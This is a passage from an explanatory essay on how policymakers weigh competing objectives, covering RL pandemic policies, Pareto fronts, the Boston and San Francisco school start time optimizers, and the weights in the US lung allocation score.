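*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026), which uses a model fitted to Italy's epidemic in early 2021, likewise combines hospital pressure, economic loss and the cost of vaccination in one formula. Other work has concentrated on making the simulations more realistic. *Neetyabhas* (2026), for example, includes simulated people who panic-buy, or who wear masks less when infections are low. A recent scoping review, *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, calls the field fragmented and says that differences in assumptions and measures make studies hard to compare.

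Greece used reinforcement learning during the pandemic to decide which travellers to test at 40 border entry points. According to Liu and colleagues, the system's only aim was to find as many asymptomatic infected travellers as possible with a limited number of tests. It therefore needed no exchange rate between health and money.

Chen and Zilka (2025) built the closest successor to the Belgian system in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, using the same kind of network. Their system has three objectives (infections, deaths and economic disruption) and a new simulator, which they developed using data from 176 countries. Elsewhere in the field, *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that systems need to handle different tasks as well as different preferences.

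### Why show officials a front

A Pareto front separates predictions from values. An epidemiologist can defend a forecast of 15,000 hospitalizations without saying how many missed contacts would be justified to prevent them. If the opposition dislikes the government's choice, it can point to another policy on the same chart, and a new government can choose again without running a new search. When an optimizer returns only one policy, critics first have to work out whether they disagree with the forecast or the weights.

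A front also suits people who form their preferences as they choose. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to help people choose from fronts, says analysts usually ask for preferences during or after the search because people form them this way.

In an epidemic, however, a front soon goes out of date. The Belgian front showed what was possible on 4 May. A government taking office in July would have inherited two months of infections and missed contacts, and needed a new front to see what was still possible. The Chinese system was better suited to this because it recalculated its options every week.

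### The value judgements inside the objectives

The researchers made several value judgements before producing a front. The Belgian measure of social burden counts every missed contact equally, so missing a contact at school is no worse than missing one in a bar. Suppose two policies lead to the same number of hospitalizations. Each person misses 300 contacts under the first, all of them in leisure time, and 280 under the second, half of them at school. The second policy dominates the first, so the first is not on the front, even though many parents would prefer it.

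Chen and Zilka calculate economic disruption as

closure strength + 5 × quarantine strength × (infected ÷ susceptible)

where "susceptible" means people with no immunity. The 5 is a tradeoff weight. It makes quarantine as disruptive as closures of the same strength once there is one infected person for every five susceptible people. Officials looking at the front would see only the resulting total. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate this measure against real economic costs.

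The formula also assigns no economic cost to vaccination. When the researchers told the system to put the economy first, it chose no measures, not even vaccination. Vaccination alone would have reduced infections in the model at no economic cost, so that policy would dominate the one the system learned. A learned front is only an approximation and can omit better policies, as it did here.

The simulation's end date also affects which policies look good. Some of the Belgian policies that minimized hospitalizations lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Hospitalizations began to rise again at the end of August, just as the simulation stopped, so the total stayed low. A minister who chose one of these policies would have faced a growing epidemic in September. Reymond and colleagues noticed the problem because infections, which rise before hospitalizations, were already high. They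 found other policies with similar totals but without this fault, and advised experts to examine what a policy does before recommending it.

A Pareto front also assumes that more of a good thing is always better. A hospital manager might want about 85 percent of beds filled, because a lower rate wastes money and a higher one leaves no room for emergencies. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) shows that the best option for someone with such a preference can be missing from the front, whichever direction the software treats as better for each objective. Measuring the distance from 85 percent instead would solve the problem, but only if the analyst asked the manager about that target before the search.

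Adding objectives would address some of these complaints. Belgium's front, for example, could have shown missed school, work and leisure contacts separately. But each extra objective makes a front larger. Osika and colleagues say that a problem with five objectives has hundreds of solutions, and that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. Because restrictions can vary continuously, a finer search could produce thousands of solutions.

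### Simulation errors and shortlists

Every point on a front comes from a simulation, so an error in the simulation can move all of them. Chen and Zilka compared simulated infections with recorded ones. Their own model's totals were off by 29 percent for the UK and 91 percent for the US. A model based on the one in the Chinese study was off by factors of hundreds or thousands. The comparison puts the second model at a disadvantage, because Chen and Zilka applied it to whole countries, while Wan and colleagues had fitted theirs to cities. In the original study, the 99 percent prediction bands usually contained the recorded number of cases.

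An error can change the exchange rates on a front as well as its position. Suppose a chart shows 10,000 hospitalizations under policy A and 20,000 under policy B, and each person misses 100 more contacts under A. If the virus spreads less easily than the model assumes, the true figures might be 3,000 and 4,000. A minister who would accept 100 missed contacts per person to prevent 10,000 hospitalizations might not do so to prevent 1,000. Chen and Zilka recommend using their system to compare the relative consequences of policies rather than to predict exact case numbers. But the minister's choice depends on the size of the difference, so knowing that A leads to fewer hospitalizations isn't enough.

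Someone also has to shorten the list, which means applying weights. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* found 127 non-dominated policies for public health spending in Thailand and recommended one as a compromise.

| Policy | Budget (billion baht) | Years of healthy life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended compromise | 18.7 | 847,000 |
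| Most cost-effective | 17.1 | 872,000 |

The recommended policy costs 1.6 billion baht more and saves about 25,000 fewer years of healthy life, so only the study's third objective, an equal distribution of benefits, could justify it. Accepting those losses for a more equal distribution may be a good trade, but a minister who sees only the recommendation will not know about the tradeoff.

Another way to pick a policy without stating any weights is to choose the "knee" of the front, which *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines as the point where the front bends most sharply.

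### How people choose from a front

There is little evidence about how well officials handle Pareto fronts. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision makers are or what help they need, and wrote that much of the research relied on researchers' assumptions or anecdotes. Most of the charting tools they reviewed were designed for experts, and it was still largely unclear how to support a city council.

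In a 2022 experiment, Dy and colleagues compared four common ways to chart many options on many objectives. They measured how the chart's complexity, the amount of data and people's experience affected the speed and accuracy of decisions, and found a limit on the number of dimensions a person can consider at once. This supports short lists with few objectives, though it is easier to test how accurately people read a chart than whether they chose a policy they would still defend a year later.

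Newer methods aim to guide people through a front instead of showing them all of it, an approach school officials in San Francisco have also tried. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) tested such a method on fronts of 30 points, with up to 15 questions per user. The method found better options in the first few questions than a rival method. But all 300 users were simulated, with fixed preferences and only slight random errors in their answers. Real people may change their minds as they learn what is possible.

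*Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) had human participants arrange the elements of a computer interface. They could design the layout themselves, move elements and receive the nearest Pareto-optimal layout, or let the software infer their priorities from their changes and search again. People can judge a screen layout by looking at it, but an official choosing an epidemic policy has to rely on forecasts of events that may be months away. Success with layouts would therefore be only weak evidence that these methods would work for officials.

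### Narrowing the weights without fixing them

Preference programming is a compromise between requiring exact weights and showing the whole front. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) uses the term for methods that accept incomplete statements about weights. A decision maker might say that one objective matters more than another, that it matters at least twice as much, or that its weight lies between two limits. One version accepts statements as loose as "cost is among the three most important objectives". The software then finds every set of weights consistent with these statements and drops any option that another option beats under all of them.

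Suppose a government is choosing among four policies for leaving a lockdown. Deaths range from 2,000 to 12,000 and economic losses from €10 billion to €50 billion, and the value the government assigns to an outcome falls linearly with each. Ministers can't agree on exact weights, but they all accept that going from the most deaths to the fewest matters at least twice as much as going from the largest loss to the smallest. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on lives must be between 2/3 and 1.

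| Policy | Deaths | Loss (€ billion) | Score if lives have weight 2/3 | Score if lives have weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 50 | 0.67 | **1.00** |
| Phased | 4,000 | 30 | **0.70** | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 7,000 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Open | 12,000 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

All four policies are on the Pareto front. The phased policy beats the moderate and open ones at both ends of the permitted range of weights, and therefore at every weight in between, so the software can drop those two. No further statement consistent with the first can restore them.

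"Twice as much" has a definite meaning here only because it compares the ranges of deaths and costs. It means that preventing 10,000 deaths is worth at least twice as much as saving €40 billion, so each life is worth at least €8 million. The strict policy prevents 2,000 more deaths than the phased one and costs €20 billion more, or €10 million for each death prevented. To choose between the two, the ministers need to agree only on whether a life is worth more or less than €10 million, not on the exact figure.

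If they can't settle even that, they need a decision rule, and the choice of rule can decide the result. One common rule picks the option with the best worst-case score. The phased policy never scores below 0.70 and the strict one can score 0.67, so this rule picks the phased policy. Another rule minimizes the largest possible regret, which is how far the chosen option could score below the best one. The strict policy is never more than 0.03 behind the phased one, while the phased policy can be 0.20 behind the strict one, so this rule picks the strict policy. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that group members may insist on whichever rule supports their favorite option, and advise agreeing on the rules in advance.

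The method may also eliminate few options when statements are vague, while narrower statements are more likely to contradict each other. Analysts may not know which question to ask next because there are so many possibilities. In its usual form, the method also relies on an additive value model, so a compromise like the 4 and 4 policy may survive the elimination but cannot come first at any weight.

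Partial statements can still narrow a very large search. The Chinese system, for example, could run for only the values of ω that the ministers' statement allows. If the government published the statement as a price, such as "at least €8 million to prevent a death", voters could see which policies it had ruled out and why.

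## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Boston and San Francisco both used optimization software to choose new start times for their public schools. Boston's school district dropped its plan in December 2017, two weeks after the city's School Committee voted for the change. San Francisco introduced a new schedule at 133 schools in August 2021. The researchers Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on both projects. In San Francisco they gave officials a tool for exploring thousands of schedules, which they had not done in Boston.

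### How the Boston optimizer worked

Staggered start times reduce transport costs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In 1990 Boston divided its schools among three start times, 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required them to rotate every five years, but it never enforced the rotation. By 2017, more than 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighborhoods.

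In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the optimizer they built at MIT. Planning full bus routes for every possible schedule would have taken too long, so the software uses a quick estimate that scores how easily one bus could serve each pair of schools at given start times. The score is best if the bus can begin its second trip as soon as it finishes the first, and it gets worse as the wait grows. Most other objectives attach a penalty to each start time a school might get. The optimizer then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of penalties on objectives such as bus costs and early high school starts. The district chose the weights, and officials could change them and ask for another schedule.

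### Where the objectives came from

The district began in 2016 with a survey that asked parents and staff to score every quarter hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. According to slides from Boston Public Schools, about 2,100 staff and the parents of about 7,500 students responded, and there were 17 meetings with interested groups.

The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that their favorite time scored 1 and their least favorite scored 0. This removed differences in how generously people scored, but it also gave a parent with a mild preference as much influence as one who would lose a job over the wrong start time. The district decided to give a parent's answer twice the weight of a staff member's.

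Parents disagreed widely, even within a single school. Raising the average preference score by one point could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to maximize the score and asked people about broader aims. Four objectives emerged:

1. More high school students should start after 8:00.
2. Fewer elementary school students should finish after 4:00.
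3. Schools with many special education students should have priority for good times.
4. Savings on buses should go to classrooms.

The district also wanted the results to be equitable. The researchers explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs, and officials compared a few of the resulting schedules. Under the one they chose, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. It would also make up to $18 million available for classrooms.

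The plan would also have distributed the most popular start times more evenly among racial and ethnic groups. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reports the district's own analysis in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review. About 54 percent of students in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the old schedule, white students were the only group for whom that hour was the most common, and only 39 percent of them had it.

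### What families objected to

The schedule changed the start time at 84 percent of schools. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents said the changes would make their children lose sleep, disrupt their own working hours and force them to pay for more after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters at a School Committee meeting carried signs such as "Families over algorithms".

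The MIT researchers noticed that most of the critics there came from wealthier parts of the city, where many families stood to lose good start times. But the local NAACP branch and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households had less flexibility to adjust. The district shelved the new start times but kept the researchers' new bus routes, which had already taken 50 buses off the road.

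None of the four objectives measured how much a family's day would change, though the researchers could have included one that did. Their technical appendix lists "limiting change from the current bell times" among the objectives they explored with the district, and explains that it requires only a penalty for any time that differs from a school's present one. The district left this objective out of the final list and learned from the protests how much weight people put on it.

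Including the objective would also have required deciding how to measure change. For example, plan A might move ten schools by 15 minutes each, while plan B moves one school by 135 minutes, from 9:30 to 7:15.

| Measure of change | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 150 | **135** |
| Total of squared minutes | **2,250** | 18,225 |
| Longest move (minutes) | **15** | 135 |

Plan B does better on total minutes, although the families at that one school would have far more reason to protest. Another complaint in Boston was that some parents with children at different schools would have had to manage three bus schedules, which none of these measures would capture. The optimizer already scored pairs of schools, so it could have penalized awkward combinations of times if the district had supplied data on which schools shared many families.

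The survey also had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students, where the NAACP's objection mattered most. Bertsimas and colleagues say it remained unclear whether poorer households wanted different times for their younger children because of their work schedules. To make the results more stable at schools with few replies, the researchers added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of parents across the city. At a school where only three parents answered, half of the parents' score therefore came from the citywide average. This is a sensible way to reduce random error, but it makes such schools look more typical than they may be.

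The researchers argued that an optimizer lets leaders follow "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of giving in to special interests. But the community had agreed only on aims, not on how much of one to give up for another. A parent can want teenagers to sleep later and still refuse to get a six-year-old to school by 7:15 so they can. The district could have used the same software to find out how much of the $18 million, and how much of the improvement for teenagers, it would lose if it changed no school's start time by more than an hour. Goodman thinks a version that prioritized stability might have won more support, though it would have been somewhat less equitable.

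### San Francisco's list of good schedules

In 2019 California passed a law that bars most middle schools from starting before 8:00 and most high schools before 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by the fall of 2022. Its schools had as many as 18 different start times, and in December 2020 the district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, he had concluded from the Boston project that letting officials explore what was possible mattered more than finding the best schedule.

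Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian set out their method in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A simpler estimate of bus costs let the software produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.
2. The researchers used it to collect a few thousand schedules that were "good enough", meaning that they would not strain the bus budget.
3. Officials opened a Google spreadsheet and ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted, and the spreadsheet showed them the best schedules that remained.
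4. They changed the constraints as they learned what was feasible.

The researchers used a simple mathematical model to explain why this should help. Officials know the district and researchers know the software, so each group keeps waiting for the other. If officials get answers only at weekly meetings, cutting the computing time from half an hour to a few seconds still leaves them waiting for the next meeting, whereas a spreadsheet they can use themselves removes the wait. The researchers concluded that reducing the two groups' dependence on each other helps more than making either one faster.

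A list of near-optimal schedules also has an advantage over a Pareto front when the model leaves out some objectives. Suppose one schedule costs $30 million, another costs $30.2 million, and they tie on every other objective in the model. The cheaper schedule dominates, so a front would omit the other. But if the more expensive schedule left 20 more schools at their current times, many officials would gladly pay the extra $200,000. They can find that schedule only if the software has kept it. The researchers still had to decide how much extra cost counted as "good enough", and that limit determined which compromises officials could see.

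By April 2021 the district had chosen a schedule with three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It saved more than $5 million a year and gave teachers at many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time, so they could train together. The researchers describe it as the first change in school start times in the United States to come from optimization.

### What San Francisco parents said a year later

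*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the study, says a majority of nearly 28,000 people surveyed approved of the changes. The study puts the number surveyed at about 27,000 parents and staff. A separate analysis, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), counted 6,304 responses, so the larger figures may refer to everyone the district contacted.

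On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral, the average satisfaction in Georgia Tech's analysis was 3.26. Satisfaction depended heavily on which time people got:

| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these averages cover the same people as the overall figure, between 39 and 63 percent of respondents got their first choice. The rest were dissatisfied on average. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents 3.41. Moving a school 30 minutes later was associated with a fall of about 0.9 points.

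Some schools had response rates below 10 percent, which is a concern. Georgia Tech's analysis adjusted for differences in race, language, special education and school, and each adjustment raised the average by no more than 0.04. But these adjustments can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answered and similar people who didn't.

The survey also left out an important group. SFUSD, the San Francisco school district, sent it only to families and staff at elementary schools and at schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. High school students, whom the state law was meant to help, and their parents had no say in the result. On the other hand, only elementary schools could take the 7:50 slot under the new law, so a majority in favor among elementary families is better evidence of acceptance than a majority among families who had gained. (Some of them may simply have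 got used to the new times by then.)

### Whether the menu made the difference

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says the Boston plan failed because people felt excluded, and credits San Francisco's interactive tools with avoiding this. The comparison is less clear than the paper suggests, partly because Boston's officials also had alternatives.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
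|---|---|---|
| What officials saw | Tradeoff curves and selected schedules | A few thousand schedules they could filter |
| Who ran new searches | Researchers | Officials could explore without them |
| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Schools when the district chose the plan | Open as usual | Teaching online |
| Result | Shelved | Adopted |

Boston shows that giving officials a choice of schedules is not enough to win public acceptance. The district had compared several compromises, but families first saw their new times in a finished plan, nine months before it was due to start. According to Goodman, the earlier consultations had not told families how the schedule might change their day, and they had no chance to try the model.

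It is less clear what San Francisco's families saw. Drossman and colleagues list parents among the people who used the tools, while UVA Darden and INFORMS say the tools were for policymakers and district leaders. If only officials used them, San Francisco's families were in much the same position as Boston's, and the menu could have helped only if it led officials to choose a schedule that families disliked less. That is possible, because INFORMS says the system showed officials how each choice would disrupt existing routines, and Boston's final list of objectives did not include disruption.

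The law and the pandemic could each also explain much of the difference. Boston's officials had to defend moving younger children to earlier starts so that teenagers could start later. In San Francisco, state law already required later starts for teenagers, so the district could not legally keep its old schedule. Families there were also returning from a year of online teaching, so the new times did not interrupt a current daily routine.

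The two cities differed in at least three large ways, so comparing them can't show how much the menu contributed. The satisfaction scores suggest the menu wasn't the only factor, since people who got their third choice were unhappy despite the interactive process. A better test would be to show one plan to some groups of parents and several plans, including that one, to other groups, then compare how many accepted it.

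### Drawing school zones in San Francisco

SFUSD's *Student Assignment Policy Research Partnerships* says the start-time project was also meant to help the district design school zones that each offered a range of start times. San Francisco's Board of Education approved the zone policy in December 2020. Most families would apply only to schools in their own zone. The policy's goals were diverse schools, shorter journeys and more predictable places. It did not set the zone boundaries, which postponed the hardest tradeoffs.

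In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer found that district staff struggled to list their requirements in advance. Some requirements became obvious only when a map showed a zone with a highway or a steep hill running through the middle. Staff also found limits easier to discuss than weights. For example, they could set a limit on the shortage of school places in any zone, then tighten or loosen it.

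The process starts with loose limits that some map can satisfy. Staff tighten them step by step until the software finds no map that meets them, keep the last set that worked, then loosen a different limit and continue. For example, they might find that a maximum shortage of 10 percent is possible only if zones may differ from the district's average poverty rate by up to 15 percentage points. Allowing a shortage of 14 percent might let them reduce that difference to 12 points. Staff still have to make a tradeoff, but they can compare feasible maps instead of naming a weight.

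This search produced 242 maps with different numbers of zones. A staff member removed those with impractical shapes or obstacles, and the district then scored the rest. It kept the 25 maps that were in the top quarter on total score and in the top half on each of the three goals. The total score therefore reintroduced weights, or something like them. The cut-offs also depended on which maps were being compared, so adding some poor maps could have moved a map that had just missed the top half into it.

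The researchers then used families' past choices to simulate where children would go to school. The table compares two of the zone plans with the present system. A high-poverty school here is one where the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch is at least 15 percent above the district average.

| Result | Present system | 6 zones | 18 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-poverty schools | 12.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
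| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Children given one of their top three choices | 87.9% | 80.4% | 74.9% |

The software limited differences in poverty between zones, but families care about the school their child attends, and with 18 zones there would be more high-poverty schools than now. Both plans would also give fewer children one of their top three choices. Losing access to a favorite school could turn families against the zone plan, as the 7:15 start did in Boston, so the district should show them how many fewer children would get a top-three choice before it settles on a map.

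The district has not yet asked most families for their preferences. Parent leaders joined the focus groups that helped choose what to measure, but the preferences behind the 25 maps came only from district staff. The district has delayed the new system until after the 2026–27 school year. The researchers built the dashboard for comparing maps in Google Sheets because the start-time spreadsheet had worked well, but even many staff found the dashboard too complicated. Their difficulty is consistent with the limited research on how people read Pareto fronts.

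### Turning comments into constraints

Jeloudar and colleagues also built a prototype that lets people ask for changes in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into a constraint, the optimizer draws new zones that satisfy it, and the person sees the new map and can respond. Researchers therefore do not have to translate each comment into mathematics. The team has not yet tested the prototype with a broad range of users.

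Drossman and colleagues tested a similar idea on a small version of the start-time problem, in which ten schools could each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, giving 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played parents, principals and administrators, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. Another language model, connected to an optimizer, had to find out the simulated person's preferences and suggest a schedule.

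Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the assistant found the schedule with the highest hidden score 65 percent of the time. With only one exchange, it succeeded 17 percent of the time, even though the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at once. Assistants with tools designed for the task did better than general chatbots, although the gap was smaller with newer models.

These results support asking for preferences during the search, not only before it. But each simulated person had a fixed formula, so the experiment could not test what happens when people change their minds after seeing a map or a schedule. Each conversation also served only one person. Even if an assistant had found an excellent schedule for each parent in Boston, the district would still have had to choose one for the whole city.

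The assistant may also mistranslate a parent's request. Drossman and colleagues found that general chatbots sometimes made modelling errors without any sign of a problem. A parent who writes "try not to change things too much" might mean the total number of minutes or the longest move at any one school, and in the earlier example the two readings lead to different plans. The assistant should therefore state its reading in plain words and show what it would mean for that parent's school before it searches again.

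## Weights in the US lung allocation score

San Francisco's school staff found limits on results easier to discuss than weights. The officials who set US policy for allocating donated lungs needed weights, because a computer has to rank about 400 waiting patients each time a donor becomes available. They adopted an additive value model with published weights. Within three months, the largest group of patients on the list was getting fewer transplants.

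The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets US lung allocation rules, overseen by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, made up of volunteers from medicine and patient groups, designed the composite allocation score, which took effect on 9 March 2023. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the original weights, and *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (OPTN, 2025) lists their replacements.

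| What earns points | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (over one year) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant (over five years) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that rules out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that rules out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Joining the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
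| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance from the donor hospital ("placement efficiency") | 10 | 15 |

Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on every attribute, and the computer offers the lungs to the patient with the highest weighted total.

The previous policy sorted patients into 36 classes by distance from the donor, age and blood type, and ranked everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. Medical need counted only within a class, through an older measure called the lung allocation score, which ran from 0 to 100. The first distance zone ended 250 nautical miles (about 288 ordinary miles) from the donor, so a very ill patient with a score of 90 at 251 nautical miles came after a patient with a score of 30 at 249.

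### Three sources of evidence

The committee began with the weights that the old policy implied. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, treated the computer's past rankings as if they were a person's choices. They took 6,466 rankings for adult donors in 2018 and looked for the points formula most likely to produce them:

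points = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × miles ± 1.008 for blood type

The formula adds the last term if the patient's blood type is identical to the donor's and subtracts it if the two are merely compatible. It also subtracts 1.6 points for children under 12, who had lower priority for adult lungs. Dividing the coefficients gives exchange rates, as in the bus corridor example. Twenty-five points of medical priority were worth 143 miles (25 × 0.040 ÷ 0.007). An identical blood type was worth 288 miles, or 50 points of medical priority.

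The formula's rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.93 on average. But its tradeoff rates were averages that nobody had chosen. The old policy ignored distance within a zone but put it ahead of every other factor at the zone's edge. Stewart and colleagues acknowledged that the value judgements they recovered may not be the ones policymakers intended.

They also reported that proximity was the most important attribute, but this is true only for the range of distances they used. Distances in their data ran to 4,415 miles, so proximity could change a patient's total by 30.9 points, while medical priority could change it by only 3.8. If the longest distance had been 500 miles, proximity could have changed the total by only 3.5 points, and medical priority would have ranked first. The exchange rate of 143 miles would have been the same either way.

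The committee then asked people what the weights should be. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) describes an online exercise in which participants used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to compare attributes such as medical urgency and travel efficiency. Alcorn argued that clinical data could show how many donors suit a patient, but not how much that should count relative to urgency, and that patients could judge this as well as doctors.

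The committee planned to compare the answers with the revealed preference results and federal law, then discuss the gaps. It did not bind itself to the majority view. This made sensible use of the old weights as a baseline that people could disagree with. One weakness of the AHP questions was that, as Alcorn describes them, they asked about attributes in general, not about particular numbers of miles or days of survival. Experiments suggest that people answering such questions pay little attention to ranges.

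The last source was a dashboard that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built with the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran OPTN. Users entered the results they wanted, and the software returned weights. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, explain how it worked:

1. The researchers generated many random sets of weights and ran each through a simulator, which replayed the waiting list using records from 2009 to 2011.
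2. For each result, such as deaths or median distance, they fitted a simple linear formula that predicted it from the weights.
3. A user chose one result to optimize and set limits on others.
4. The software used the linear formulas to find the best weights within seconds, without running the slow simulator again.

In one example, the user asked for the fewest deaths, with a median distance of at most 200 miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. The software found weights that cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

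If no weights could meet every target, the software minimized the total relative shortfall. This rule also implies a tradeoff. If each percentage point counts equally, missing a target of 930 deaths by 10 percent is as bad as missing a target of 200 miles by 10 percent, so 93 deaths count as much as 20 miles. Few committee members would have accepted that rate if it had been stated to them explicitly.

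### Weights on means and weights on ends

People care about deaths, long journeys and unequal access for their own sake. The weights in the score are a means of changing these outcomes, and the best weights depend on facts such as where donors live and which offers hospitals accept. Someone who cares mainly about preventing deaths could reasonably give proximity a weight of 10 if lowering it further would prevent almost no additional deaths.

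This makes the AHP answers hard to use. A participant who calls urgency three times as important as distance is probably describing the results they want. Putting a three-to-one ratio into the score would treat that answer as a technical setting and might produce very different results.

Targets for outcomes are also likely to last longer than weights. If the number of donors doubled, people might still accept the same number of extra miles to prevent a death, but the committee would need new weights to achieve that tradeoff. Papalexopoulos and colleagues add that committees find outcomes more intuitive to debate than weights, and the 2026 heart transplant project also asked about outcomes.

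Some attributes matter for reasons that no outcome target would capture. The 5 points for living donors partly reflect what the public thinks is owed to someone who gave away a kidney. The dashboard's example gave living donors no weight because none of the user's targets concerned them. The committee had to judge directly how much weight they should get.

### Choosing 10 percent at the bend of a curve

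To set the weight on placement efficiency, the MIT team plotted waiting list deaths against median distance. For each limit on distance, the software found the weights that gave the fewest deaths without widening gaps in transplant rates between patient groups. In the simulation, some of these policies prevented more than 100 deaths a year with the same median distance as the old policy, so they were better than it however much weight distance was given.

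After that, preventing more deaths required longer journeys. Papalexopoulos and colleagues saw an "inflection point" at a weight of about 10 percent, and the committee chose 10 percent. Lower weights lengthened journeys without preventing many more deaths, while higher weights shortened journeys but let deaths rise quickly.

Choosing the bend of a curve still involves a judgment about how many miles to trade for a death, because the position of the bend on a smooth curve depends on the scale of the axes. This would be true, for example, if yearly deaths equaled 40,000 divided by the median distance.

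| Median distance (miles) | Deaths a year | Extra miles to prevent one more death | The curve bends most sharply here if 100 miles take up as much space as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 400 deaths |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 100 deaths |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | 25 deaths |
| 800 | 50 | 16 | 6.25 deaths |

If the chart gives 100 miles the same length as 100 deaths, the curve bends most sharply at 200 miles. If someone stretches the vertical axis so that 100 miles match 25 deaths, the bend moves to 400 miles, although the data are the same. A committee that picks the bend on the second chart will add about 4 miles to the median journey to prevent a death, but not much more, because the axes equate 100 miles with 25 deaths, or 4 miles per death.

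A curve has a real corner where it is nearly flat on one side of a point and steep on the other. That point stays the same however the chart is stretched, and it is the best choice under a wide range of weights on miles and deaths. The MIT team's description suggests that the lung curve had something close to a corner, which would make 10 percent a reasonable choice. The committee could have defended it better by publishing the slope on each side, so that the public could see how many miles it had accepted to prevent a death and how many it had refused.

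The curve was also only a forecast. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that the actual median distance was 193 miles in the three months before the new score took effect and 379 miles in the summer of 2023.

### A weight of 5 that gave type O half a point

Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, whereas patients of every other type can receive type O lungs as well as their own. The old policy usually protected type O patients by offering lungs first to people whose blood type was identical to the donor's. The new score dropped that preference and relied on points for blood type, with a weight of 5 out of 100. The rating was

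rating = (100ᵖ − 1) ÷ 99

where p is the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out. For type O, p was almost exactly one half. That gives a rating of 0.091, and 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points.

| Blood type | Donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

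Blood type had a nominal weight of 5 points, but a patient could earn all 5 only if their blood type ruled out every donor, and no such blood type exists. Its effective weight, the largest difference it could make between two real patients, was 0.455 points.

The committee used the same curve for blood type as for antibodies, which can rule out nearly every donor, so that patients who lost the same share of donors got the same points whatever the cause. It made the curve steep to help the patients who were hardest to match. But anyone who read the published weight of 5 for blood type would have overestimated its influence elevenfold.

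A type O patient expected to survive 250 days of the next year without a transplant earns 1.83 points for urgency. When type O lungs became available, a type A patient who was equal in every other respect would have ranked higher if expected to survive fewer than 235 days. Under the old policy, if both were in the same distance zone, the type O patient would have come first however ill the type A patient was.

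The two survival weights were both 25, but they also have different effects. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) gives the ranges among adults on the list. Expected survival after a transplant ran from 689 to 1,740 days, worth between 9.4 and 23.8 points, a spread of about 14. Urgency points ran from about 0 to 24, but half the patients were expected to survive at least 328 days on the waiting list and so got no more than 0.4 points for urgency. Urgency therefore dominates when a patient is close to death but hardly affects how two typical patients rank.

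### How a simulator hid the problem

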